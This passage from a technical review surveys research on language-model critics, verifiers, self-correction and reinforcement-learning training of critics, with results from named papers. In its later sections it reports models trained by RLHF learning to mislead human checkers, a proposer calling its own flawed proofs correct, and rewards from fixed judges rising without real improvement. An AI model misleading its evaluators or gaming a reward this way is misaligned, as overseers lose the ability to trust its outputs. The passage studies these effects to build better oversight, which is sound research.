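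The formula's predictions can be far from the results they report. For workflows, they estimate p at 0.81, c at 0.48 and f at 0.2, which implies a loss of about 40 points, but they observed a loss of 7. One likely reason is that 0.48 is the share of added operations that addressed a real problem, not the share of operations that the critic judged correctly. Some operations may also survive revision after the critic wrongly challenges them. The condition is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting results.

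Whether criticism helps doesn't depend simply on whether the task is finding errors or generating content. When Claude had to supply corrected values for faulty cells, criticism raised F1 from 0.206 to 0.467, and the critic could check each correction against the table. In a workflow, however, each operation may depend on earlier ones, so a single false objection can spoil several steps.

### A critic that runs code

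Parmar and colleagues then let the critic write and run Python queries on the data table before objecting. They also tried having the proposer act only on objections that cited specific evidence in the data. The table gives the workflow score for Claude.

| Design | Score | Change from proposer alone, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer alone | 0.814 | |
| Proposer checks its own work by running code | 0.801 | −1.3 |
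| Critic without code | 0.743 | −7.0 |
| Critic with code | 0.817 | +0.3 |
| Critic with code, and the evidence rule | 0.867 | +5.3 |

The loss of 7.0 points and the gain of 5.3 are statistically significant. For Qwen3, running code also turned a loss of 11.4 points into a gain of 2.4. In an earlier test, Claude followed 95% of objections without the evidence rule and 60% with it. Following fewer objections at random would shrink the gains and losses equally. The rule helps because the objections it filters out are more often false, which lowers the effective rate of false objections.

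Parmar and colleagues conclude that a separate critic is essential, since the proposer gained nothing from running code on its own. Their design doesn't fully support this, because the proposer checking itself did not use the evidence rule, and without that rule the separate critic was only 1.6 points better. They did not test a proposer that checks its own work with code and revises only on evidence.

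The gain is also less impressive because of what the score measures. A short program could check whether an operation refers to an existing column by looking at the table's header. An objection backed by a query is closer to checkable evidence than to an opinion, and part of the credit belongs to the code that produced it.

### Majority pressure

Agreement among agents in a discussion can have the same effect as an objection that a proposer accepts too readily. Wu, Li and Li (2025) examined this in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* with logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. The agents must work out each character's role from what the characters say. They first propose a full solution, then discuss one character at a time and decide after each discussion whether to change their answer. A vote on each character determines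 the final solution.

This format shows each agent's answer before and after every exchange. Agents that started in a correct majority still had the right answer after the exchange more than 97% of the time. Agents that started in a wrong majority ended with the right answer far less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in only 3.6% in one of its teams. Abandoning a wrong majority contributed more to the team's final accuracy than any other kind of change.

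Wu and colleagues attribute these figures to majority pressure, but some of the effect could have other causes. An agent in a wrong majority has made the mistake itself and may just be keeping its own answer. The characters that most of the team gets wrong are also probably the hardest ones. Separating majority pressure from an agent's tendency to keep its answer would require a comparison with agents that made the same mistake while their teammates had the right answer.

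The discussions nevertheless raised the share of puzzles that the team solved completely from 17% to 69% with four characters and from 3% to 36% with eight. Individual agents also improved, from 35% to 77% on the smaller puzzles. These gains don't contradict the martingale theorem, which assumes that agents only count one another's answers. Here the agents exchanged arguments about statements that they could check for consistency, and some teams mixed strong and weak models.

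Discussion also made each agent reconsider every character separately, which might have helped even without teammates. The experiments varied the size and composition of the team, the order and number of rounds, the difficulty of the puzzles and whether agents saw one another's confidence, but none had an agent reconsider the characters alone. In a statistical analysis of 745 puzzle attempts, the agents' initial accuracy was the strongest predictor of the final result, and a second round of discussion had no significant effect.

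### Abstaining instead of revising

A system can also withhold an answer when the critic objects. A false objection then withholds a right answer but doesn't replace it with a wrong one. If the proposer is again right 80% of the time and the critic has c = 0.75, the critic accepts 60 right answers and 5 wrong ones out of 100. The system reports these 65, of which 92% are right, and withholds the other 35. Revision with the same critic would produce an answer every time but lower accuracy to 73.5%.

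*Trust but Verify* tests a design of this kind on multiple-choice questions. The proposer supports its answer with three to five claims that the critic can check separately. The critic can accept the argument, reject it or challenge the claim it finds most suspicious. If challenged, the proposer defends the claim and may change its answer. In the standard setting, if the critic has not accepted by its twelfth turn, the exchange ends in rejection. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the critic accepts it and the proposer never changed its answer during the exchange. The system treats any change as a sign of doubt, even if the new answer is better.

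On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as proposer and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as critic reported answers to 77% of the questions, and 84.2% of these were right. Accuracy on the remaining questions was about 30 percentage points lower. GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4-mini as critic reported only 43% of answers. Of these, 97.6% were right, compared with about 63% of the rest.

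In terms of error rates, the Claude pair let through about half of its wrong answers and withheld about one in six of its right ones. The GPT pair let through only about 5% of its wrong answers but withheld almost half of its right ones. The GPT pair would suit a system that can send questions to an expert when their answers are withheld, and the Claude pair would suit one where most questions need an immediate answer.

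The method still depends on a critic that can tell right answers from wrong ones. On GPQA Diamond, accepted answers were more accurate than rejected ones by 6.6 to 34.8 percentage points, depending on the model pair. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection of expert questions, this difference disappeared or reversed for some weaker pairs. Developers cannot detect this failure from an individual exchange. They have to compare the accuracy of accepted and rejected answers on a sample of questions with known answers.

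## Experiments that replace the critic with a verifier

Revision and abstention help only if the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones. For some tasks, a short program can check answers without error. Researchers can keep the proposer, replace the critic with the program and count how many more problems the system solves.

### The same proposer, checked in two ways

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, ran this comparison with GPT-4 on three kinds of problem. In Game of 24, the proposer must combine four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24, and an algebra program can check the answer. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network with a fixed number of colours so that no two linked points match, and a simple loop can check the colours at both ends of every link. In planning, it must rearrange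 blocks in Blocksworld, or solve the same puzzles in Mystery Blocksworld, where unrelated words replace the usual terms. The plan validator VAL can check the plans for both.

GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds per problem. Depending on the condition, GPT-4 or the verifier checked each answer and either accepted it or returned a critique, and the next prompt contained all earlier attempts and critiques. In another condition, Stechly and colleagues gave no critiques and repeated the original question until the verifier accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, out of 100 of each kind.

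| Problem | Single answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Verifier, "right" or "wrong" only | Verifier names first error | Verifier, 15 fresh attempts | Verifier, 25 fresh attempts | Vote among 15 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 | 6 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 | 14 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 | 42 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 | 4 |

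GPT-4's score fell on three of the four problem sets when it checked its own answers, but rose on all four when the verifier checked them. With 15 answers to each colouring problem, selecting one by vote solved 14% of the problems, and using the verifier solved 40%. GPT-4 had often produced a correct colouring that neither a vote nor its own judgement could identify.

Stechly and colleagues also measured GPT-4's error rates as a critic on larger sets of proposed answers. The last column below shows the accuracy of a critic that rejects every answer.

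| Problem | False acceptance rate | False objection rate | Accuracy | Accuracy of rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10% | 21% | 87% | 75% |
| Graph colouring | 7% | 96% | 72% | 76% |
| Blocksworld | 19% | 15% | 72% | 69% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97% | 80% | 79% |

On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly every answer, and its accuracy looks respectable only because most of the answers were wrong. In Blocksworld, its false acceptance rate was 19%. This is far below the 84% that Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, but close to the rough estimate of 20% for all the plans in that earlier test.

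Later attempts at graph colouring must have been worse than the first, so false objections alone don't explain the collapse. If every new attempt had been right 16% of the time, like the first, a loop with these error rates would have ended with a correct colouring about 13% of the time, but it did so only 2% of the time. The critiques are a likely cause, since GPT-4 complained about links that didn't exist and often missed the real violation. In Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

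### What the text of a critique adds

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from making enough guesses and checking them with a sound verifier, regardless of what the critique contained. Their results support this for three of the four problem sets, where fresh attempts did about as well as attempts guided by error messages. Fresh attempts also use fewer tokens, because the prompt doesn't grow with every round.

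Blocksworld is an exception that the paper does not discuss. Naming the first error raised the score to 87%, compared with 60% for a bare "wrong" and 68% for 15 fresh attempts. These differences are too large to be due to chance. The proposer may be able to work out which part of a plan to repair from a message that a particular move is impossible, whereas it learns little about which expression to try next from "this makes 12, not 24". However, *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), which uses VAL on planning problems, reports that accurate feedback occasionally rescues a nearly correct plan but does not do so reliably.

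A verifier also can't supply an answer that the proposer never produces. GPT-4 solved 40% of the graph colouring problems with 15 attempts at each, and ten more attempts added only four percentage points. If every attempt had an independent 16% chance of success on every graph, 15 attempts would have solved 93%, so there must be many graphs for which GPT-4 almost never found a solution.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

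The puzzles in this comparison are unlike most questions people ask a language model. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead tested self-correction on school mathematics and general knowledge. A model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the researchers used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the answer was right. In the other, which they call intrinsic self-correction, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

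| Model and test | First answer | After correction, with answer key | After two rounds, without answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction while using the answer key in this way. The key prevents right answers from being revised, so the models don't have to decide when to revise, which they did badly on their own. On multiple-choice questions, it also helps a model that is only guessing. The common-sense questions have five options, so guessing among the remaining four would fix half of the wrong answers in two tries. GPT-3.5 with the answer key fixed 57%.

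Huang and colleagues found other weaknesses in the earlier evidence. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that discussed school mathematics problems for two rounds answered 83.0% correctly, using nine responses per problem. A vote among nine independent responses answered 88.2% correctly. On a constrained writing task, a published gain from self-correction, from 44% to 67%, depended on a feedback prompt that contained instructions missing from the original request. When they added those instructions to the original request, the first draft scored 81.8% and self-correction reduced this to 75.1%.

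The drop also depended on the wording of the review request. Llama-2's accuracy on the mathematics questions fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after one round when it was asked to report serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it was asked to verify the answer and explain. As with the proof and code critics, asking for problems seems to produce more false objections.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

These results led Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University, who ran the GPT-4 comparison, to propose LLM-Modulo, a general version of the planning loop introduced earlier. They describe the loop as follows:

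1. The user states the problem, and the language model helps to fill in missing details.
2. The language model proposes a plan.
3. Modules called reformulators, which may use the language model again, translate the plan into the format that each check requires.
4. "Hard" critics, which are verifiers such as VAL, a simulator or a set of unit tests, check whether the plan is correct. "Soft" critics, which may be language models, comment on matters such as style and the user's preferences.
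5. If all the hard critics accept the plan, the system can return it. Otherwise, a controller combines the complaints into a single prompt, possibly with a request for a different kind of plan, and the loop returns to step 2.

An expert approves the formal description of the available actions once per domain, and the user clarifies the request once per problem. People don't prompt the model during the loop, partly because someone who knows the answer could unknowingly steer the model towards it.

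With GPT-4 as proposer and VAL as verifier, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of problems in Logistics, a package-delivery domain, within 15 rounds. It solved only about 10% of problems in Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rarely proposed a plausible plan. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) ran the same code with other models, and accuracy in Blocksworld ranged from 0% with the weakest proposer to 82% with the best.

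Kambhampati and colleagues also applied the design to travel planning, where requests are written in ordinary language and involve budgets and varied attractions. Earlier methods with GPT-3.5-Turbo had satisfied all the constraints in 0.7% of cases, and the loop raised this about sixfold, to around 4%. A language model helped to list the necessary checks and wrote the code for many of them, so the guarantee held only if that code was correct. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional planning program may need orders of magnitude fewer resources than their loop for the problems it can solve.

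### How far newer models have closed the gap

The models that followed GPT-4 could already check plans to some degree, so the claim that language models can't was too strong. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) tested models from October 2024 in a loop of planning and self-critique. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 49.8% to 89.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68% to 89.5%. VAL scored the final plans but gave the models no feedback during the loop.

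The critique prompt probably made much of the difference. It contained the definition of every action and instructions to go through the plan in order, check that each action was possible and write down the resulting state, which is the procedure VAL follows. When Bohnet and colleagues took a majority vote over five such critiques in Blocksworld, the loop did almost as well as one that used VAL as the critic. The proposer's prompt also included worked examples of other problems, which improved its initial plans.

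These gains came on small puzzles and varied by task and model. On Logistics problems with up to eight packages, self-critique raised accuracy only from 18.9% to 32.8%, and Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, gained nothing in Blocksworld. One version of the critique prompt included example critiques whose verdicts Bohnet and colleagues had checked with a validator, so that version relied partly on external verification.

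Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have since become far better proposers. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini planned better than ordinary language models but cost much more, and that adding a verifier improved the results further. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested newer models on 360 new problems, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20, but GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner. After Corrêa and colleagues replaced all names with random strings, Gemini still solved 231 problems and GPT-5 solved 152.

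Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the original problems. Corrêa and colleagues ran VAL on every plan and discarded the invalid ones, because the model's output doesn't guarantee that a plan is valid. Their experiment didn't test whether Gemini could identify its own failures.

The evidence on checking is more mixed than the evidence on proposing. *CORE* (2026) compares voting among eight answers with self-refinement, in which a model revises its answer using its own feedback. On a block-moving task, self-refinement beat voting by 55.0% to 48.0% with one model and by 59.5% to 54.5% with another. On Game of 24, voting led by three points with both models. With 200 problems per task, these differences could partly be chance. GPT-4 similarly gained from self-critique in Blocksworld but not in Game of 24.

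In *As Expected?* (2026), Qwen3.6-Flash carried out a task and judged whether each action had the expected result. Its judgments matched human labels in 87% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones, where it had to interpret changes in the state of objects or the relations between them. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that longer self-corrections are associated with lower accuracy in small language models, including reasoning models. This could be because long corrections introduce errors, or because harder questions lead to longer corrections.

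None of these studies repeats the full 2024 comparison with a current reasoning model. They suggest that careful self-checking can come close to a verifier on small puzzles whose rules fit in a prompt, but there is no similar evidence for larger or less formal problems. In the proof tests reported earlier, where no such rules were available, GPT-5.5 accepted 27% of the wrong proofs. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) treats self-correction as a case-by-case choice and tests whether signals available before a revision can predict when it is worth making.

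### What a verifier leaves unchecked

A verifier is sound only for the rules written into it. VAL guarantees that a plan reaches the goal in the formal description of the world. If that description omits that trucks need fuel, VAL will accept a delivery plan in which the truck runs out of fuel halfway.

The risk grows when a language model writes the description. In one experiment in *SokoBench* (2026), reasoning models translated box-pushing puzzles into a formal planning language, and a planning program solved the result. A parser checked whether each translation was well formed, and the models received the result of that check. A translation that puts a box on the wrong square can still be well formed, and the planner will then return a correct solution to a different puzzle. The researchers had written and checked the general rules themselves, so the main remaining risk was in the models'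 descriptions of individual puzzles. The method was also considerably slower than letting the models reason alone.

Proof assistants have the same limitation. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove something about infinite sequences of natural numbers that never increase, but the formal statement is about sequences that always decrease. No such sequence exists, because the numbers would eventually fall below zero. Any conclusion about one is therefore trivially true, and the assistant will accept a short proof unrelated to the intended theorem. The proof is valid, but somebody still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one.

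Test suites are weaker still, because they check a program on a limited number of cases. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that counts a repair as correct if it passes the tests. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, also found many faulty tests.

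A verifier makes a false objection when a test rejects a correct solution. This can happen if, for example, the test requires a function name that the task never mentions. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was well suited to finding such overly strict tests because OpenAI selected problems that models tended to fail. Overly lenient tests would mostly be attached to problems that models appear to have solved, so the audit provides little evidence of how common they are.

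Lenient tests matter most when a system makes many attempts. Suppose a proposer writes a correct program once in 100 attempts, and the tests pass every correct program but also 1% of the wrong ones. About half of the programs that pass will then be wrong. Repeated sampling worked in the GPT-4 experiments because the puzzle verifiers never accepted a wrong answer. A test suite with even small gaps lets some wrong programs pass, and the harder the problem, the more of them pass for each correct one.

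### Critics with tools

Some critics consult a tool before giving an opinion, which places them between a critic that relies on its own judgement and a verifier that follows fixed rules. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind. A language model answers a question, uses a tool to gather evidence about its answer, writes a critique and revises the answer. The tool is a web search for factual questions, a Python interpreter for mathematics and a toxicity-scoring service for offensive text.

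Search helped with factual questions. On AmbigNQ, a set of ambiguous questions, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 51.8% to 62.0% with search and to 55.2% without it. On HotpotQA, where answers combine several facts, accuracy rose from 32.7% to 40.3% with search and to 33.1% without it.

Gou and colleagues conclude that outside feedback is crucial, but their results for mathematics are weaker evidence for this. Across three tests, ChatGPT gained an average of 7.0 points when it was given the results of running its programs and 5.5 points when it was not, so the interpreter was responsible for little of the improvement. An older model, text-davinci-003, lost 3.3 points on one of the tests with or without those results. Running a program reveals crashes and implausible results, but a program that solves the wrong equation can still run without errors.

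The results on offensive text look much stronger. The measured probability of a toxic continuation fell from 19% to 4% with the tool and rose to 22% without it. However, the service that the critic consulted was also used to score the final text. The experiment shows that the loop can lower that service's score, but a separate measure is needed to show that readers would find the text less offensive.

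Even with search, the critic loop changed some right answers to wrong ones. These changes account for the difference between the loop's 62.0% accuracy on AmbigNQ and the 69.6% it reached when Gou and colleagues used the answer key to restrict revision to wrong answers.

For factual questions, Gou and colleagues also compared revision guided by critiques with generating new answers from scratch and using the answer key to pick the best. Revision did better by 3.3 points on average with ChatGPT and 4.5 with text-davinci-003. This differs from the GPT-4 result on most of the puzzles, probably because of what the critiques contained. A web search can supply a fact the proposer lacked, while an error message about a puzzle contains only what the proposer could have worked out from the rules.

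In a more recent design, the tool gives the final verdict. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-5 translate a plan and its goal into the input language of NuSMV, a program that checks whether a formal model of a system has a given property. NuSMV then labels the plan valid or invalid, though some cases remain unknown. NuSMV's reasoning is reliable, but its verdict can be wrong if the translation is wrong. The reported accuracy excludes the unknown cases.

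The data-cleaning critic ran code, but language models still made the decision. The critic brought a significant gain only when the proposer ignored objections that came without evidence. A tool helps most when its output determines what happens next, rather than the critic's summary of that output.

### The designs compared

For many everyday tasks, nobody has a complete verifier. In *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied travel plans, course timetables and fitness programmes, and found that language models were much better at comparing partial plans than at producing correct ones outright. A comparison can guide a search towards promising plans, but it can't establish that the preferred plan is acceptable, because both plans may break the same constraint.

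The choice of design therefore depends on how much of the task can be written as rules. In the table, "verifier plus critic" means a system in which the verifier makes the final decision and the critic's output is only advisory.

| Design | What it guarantees | Where it can be used | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | Nothing | Any task, but with the best evidence on small problems with explicit rules | The model repeats its own mistakes as a critic, or rejects a right answer and replaces it with a worse one |
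| Separate critic | Nothing beyond error rates measured on similar work | Any task with enough labelled examples to measure those rates | The critic shares the proposer's errors, or its false objections spoil good work |
| Critic with tools | The tool's output is as reliable as the tool, but the critic may misread it | Tasks where a search, a query or running code can produce relevant evidence | The critic asks the tool the wrong question, translates the task wrongly or ignores the result |
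| Verifier alone | Every accepted answer satisfies the rules or tests in the verifier | Puzzles, formal proofs, planning with a formal model, and software with good tests | The rules differ from what the user wanted, faulty tests reject right answers, or the proposer never finds a right one |
| Verifier plus critic | The same as the verifier alone, since the critic can't overrule it | The same tasks, especially when an explanation helps with repair or when style also matters | Misleading advice wastes attempts, and requirements that only the critic checks have no guarantee |

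## Training runs: what critics are rewarded for and what they learn

Most of the critics described so far were general-purpose models following a prompt. Developers can also train a critic by reinforcement learning. The critic writes several critiques, a program or another model gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring critiques more likely. The reward may be for matching a known label, persuading a judge, improving the proposer's next draft or catching errors by a proposer that is also in training. A critic can score well on any of these and still accept wrong work or object to flaws that aren't there.

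### Matching a known label

The most direct reward is based on comparing the critic's verdict with the correct one. It penalises both false acceptances and false objections, but does not depend on the critic's reasons. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem this causes with mathematical proofs, and a remedy.

They collected 17,503 contest problems and had a language model write proofs. Mathematicians then graded a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with sound logic but minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The critic, which the paper calls a verifier, had to summarise the flaws in a proof and then grade it. Its reward was

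R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where s is the expert's grade, s′ is the critic's grade, and R_format is 1 if the response contains both a summary and a grade.

Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0 because its induction step fails. A critic that scores it 0 gets the full reward whether it identifies the failed step or wrongly objects to a valid inequality. The reward discourages the critic from marking down correct proofs, but it does not penalize invented reasons for marking down flawed ones.

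The remedy is meta-verification, which checks the critique itself. Mathematicians graded a set of critiques on whether the reported flaws existed and justified the grade. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades, and multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's score:

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta.

The critic that faults the valid inequality now earns no reward if the meta-verifier detects the error. On held-out proofs, the critiques' average meta-verifier score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while grading accuracy stayed the same. This fits the diagnosis that the critic could already recognise weak proofs but needed to be rewarded for describing their flaws truthfully. But the meta-verifier was used both to reward the critic and to measure its improvement, so some of the rise may come from critiques that score higher without being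 more accurate. Having mathematicians count the invented flaws before and after training would provide stronger evidence.

### From critic to proposer and back

Shao and colleagues then used the critic's grades as the reward for training a proposer. They noticed that a proposer asked to write a proof and review it in one response tended to call the proof correct, even when the separate critic easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-review part of the reward:

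R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z).

Here R_Y is the critic's grade for the proof. R_Z is high if the proposer's grade for its own proof matches the critic's and the self-review passes meta-verification. The table shows the highest reward the proposer can earn in five cases.

| Critic's grade for the proof | Proposer's grade for its own proof | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
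| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Admitting a flaw pays better than hiding it, and repairing it pays best.

As the proposer improved, its remaining errors became harder to find, and the critic needed new labelled proofs to keep up. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The critic writes several independent reviews of each new proof. When a review reports a flaw, several meta-verifications check whether the flaw is real, and their votes decide whether the review is upheld. If enough of the reviews that give the lowest grade are upheld, the proof receives that grade. If no reported flaw is upheld, the proof receives a 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are left out.

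In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. The procedure fails when every review misses a flaw, because the proof then gets a label of 1 and further training rewards the critic for accepting it. Repeated runs of one critic tend to miss the same flaws, so extra reviews offer limited protection.

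In its hardest test, the final model wrote and reviewed its own proofs, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 reviews. Mathematicians then graded the best proofs for 24 competition problems. The model fully solved 20, including five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its proofs for those 20 had passed all 64 reviews. For the other four, it usually identified real flaws in its proofs. This is encouraging, but four unsolved problems are too few to estimate a false acceptance rate.

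### Winning over a judge

When no correct label is available, a judge can set the reward, giving 1 to the side the judge favours and 0 to the other. The debate theorems assume similar rewards, but they also assume that the opponent can expose a false step. Without such an opponent, a debater gets the same reward for misleading the judge as for informing the judge.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models by having them debate copies of themselves about long reading passages. Language model judges answered more questions correctly when the debaters had been trained to win. Training consultants to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve the judges' accuracy.

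*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that people accepted more of a model's wrong answers after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are expected to approve of. People had a few minutes to check each answer. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems, although the models had become no better at either task. The trained models were proposers, and no critic took part.

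These findings are compatible if the presence of an opponent explains why they differ. The consultancy comparison in the debate experiment supports that explanation, because its consultants also learned to please a judge, but without an opponent. Comparing the two papers directly is less informative, since one used language models as judges and the other used people.

Later work has not settled how far the benefit of debate training extends. Guan and Hou's training did not produce reliably truthful debaters, but they used very small models and a different game. Elasky and colleagues did not train their debaters to win.

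*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives more evidence that a fixed judge is a risky source of reward, because its score can keep rising after the quality of the text has stopped improving. The paper trained models to write short biographies using scores from ArmoRM, a fixed model that rates text. In four-sentence biographies by a 4-billion-parameter model, the average number of correct facts rose from 10.1 to 14.5 and the number of wrong facts from 6.4 to 8.7, so the share of facts that were correct barely changed. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this share fell from 70% to 65%. The results for eight-sentence biographies were better, with gains of six to seven points, so a fixed judge doesn't always fail.

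### Improving the proposer's answer

In critique-passing, the critic's reward can depend on whether the proposer's revised answer matches an answer key. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Critique-RL* that this reward did not produce critics that could tell right answers from wrong ones, although it seems to measure what a critique is for.

The experiments tested three versions on school mathematics problems, with a fixed proposer and a critic, both built on Qwen2.5-3B. Let r(y) be 1 if the original answer y is right and 0 otherwise, and define r(y′) the same way for the revised answer y′.

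- The refinement reward is r(y′).
- The difference reward is r(y′) − r(y).
- The correction reward is 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

The refinement and difference rewards produced cautious critics. The proposer kept its right answers more often but fixed few additional wrong ones. The correction reward produced aggressive critics, which led the proposer to fix more wrong answers but did not effectively stop it from changing right ones to wrong ones. In every case, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

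The refinement and difference rewards probably had similar effects because they rank critiques of the same answer in the same order. The original answer is fixed before the critic writes, so subtracting r(y) changes the reward of every critique of that answer by the same amount.

A reward based on revision distorts the critic's verdict. Suppose an objection leads the proposer to fix a wrong answer 20% of the time and to spoil a right one 60% of the time, while an accepted answer stays as it is. If the critic thinks the answer is wrong with probability q, objecting changes its expected refinement reward by 0.2q − 0.6(1 − q). This is positive only if q is above 0.75, so a critic that is 70% sure of an error should accept the answer. Under the correction reward, the penalty for spoiling a right answer is only a fifth as large, so objecting raises the expected reward whenever q is above 0.375.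 The critic should then object to many answers that it thinks are probably right.

### Rewarding the verdict as well

The remedy in *Critique-RL* has two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. In the second, its reward is

r(y′) + 0.2 × r_dis,

where r_dis is the reward from the first stage. A penalty also keeps the critic close to the version that the first stage produced.

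The table gives results on MATH, a set of competition problems. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards the critic only through the revised answer.

| Critic | Final accuracy, 3B models | Correct verdicts, 3B models | Final accuracy, 7B models | Correct verdicts, 7B models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | | 45.7% | |
| Trained to imitate example critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.9% | 71.4% |
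| Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% | 58.4% | 85.2% |

The 3B proposer's first answers were wrong 63% of the time, so a critic that rejected every answer would be right 63% of the time. CTRL's verdicts were correct 69.3% of the time, which is only slightly better. CTRL still raised final accuracy by nine points compared with using no critic, so a critic can help a proposer even while judging its answers badly.

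Including the label in the reward seems to matter more than training in two stages. When Xi and colleagues skipped the first stage for the 3B models, final accuracy fell by one point and the share of correct verdicts fell to 79.7%, still far above CTRL. When they kept the first stage but removed the verdict safeguards from the second, that share fell to 77.7%.

The paper's headline gain of 9.0 points for the 7B models is Critique-RL's average improvement over using no critic, across three tests. Its average improvement over CTRL is 3.9 points.

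### Critics trained for one proposer

A critique that helps one proposer may not help another. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, studied this in creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key. When they replaced a critic with a larger one, a model judge rated the critiques more highly, but the same proposer's revisions hardly improved. Revisions improved much more when they gave the same critiques to a larger proposer.

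They therefore trained critics for a particular proposer with a reward called TAIScore. A model judge, gpt-oss-120B, reads the request, the first draft, the critique and the revision. It rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the revision follows the critique, whether the criticised aspect improves and whether everything remains faithful to the request. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the reward. The critic writes four critiques of each draft, and the same proposer revises the draft once for each critique, so training can compare the critiques under the same conditions.

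The table shows how much different kinds of feedback raised the scores of drafts on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote and revised all the drafts, which averaged 72.3 before revision.

| Feedback before revision | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| None | 0.97 |
| Critique by gpt-oss-120B, without special training | 1.49 |
| Critique by an 8B critic rewarded for the quality of the critique alone | 1.90 |
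| Critique by an 8B critic rewarded for the quality of the revision alone | 2.11 |
| Critique by an 8B critic rewarded with TAIScore | 2.78 |

Revising the draft without a critique accounts for about a third of the largest gain. Most of the rest depends on having a critique written for that draft, since revising with a critique of a different draft gave worse results than revising with no critique.

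Kim and colleagues next trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of drafts and better revisions, using different critics to produce the revisions. With a critic trained for Qwen3-8B, its score rose to 76.0. With critics trained for two smaller proposers, it rose to 75.1 and 74.6, below the 75.4 it reached with the untrained gpt-oss-120B as the critic. Alternating between training the critic and training the proposer raised the score to 76.7.

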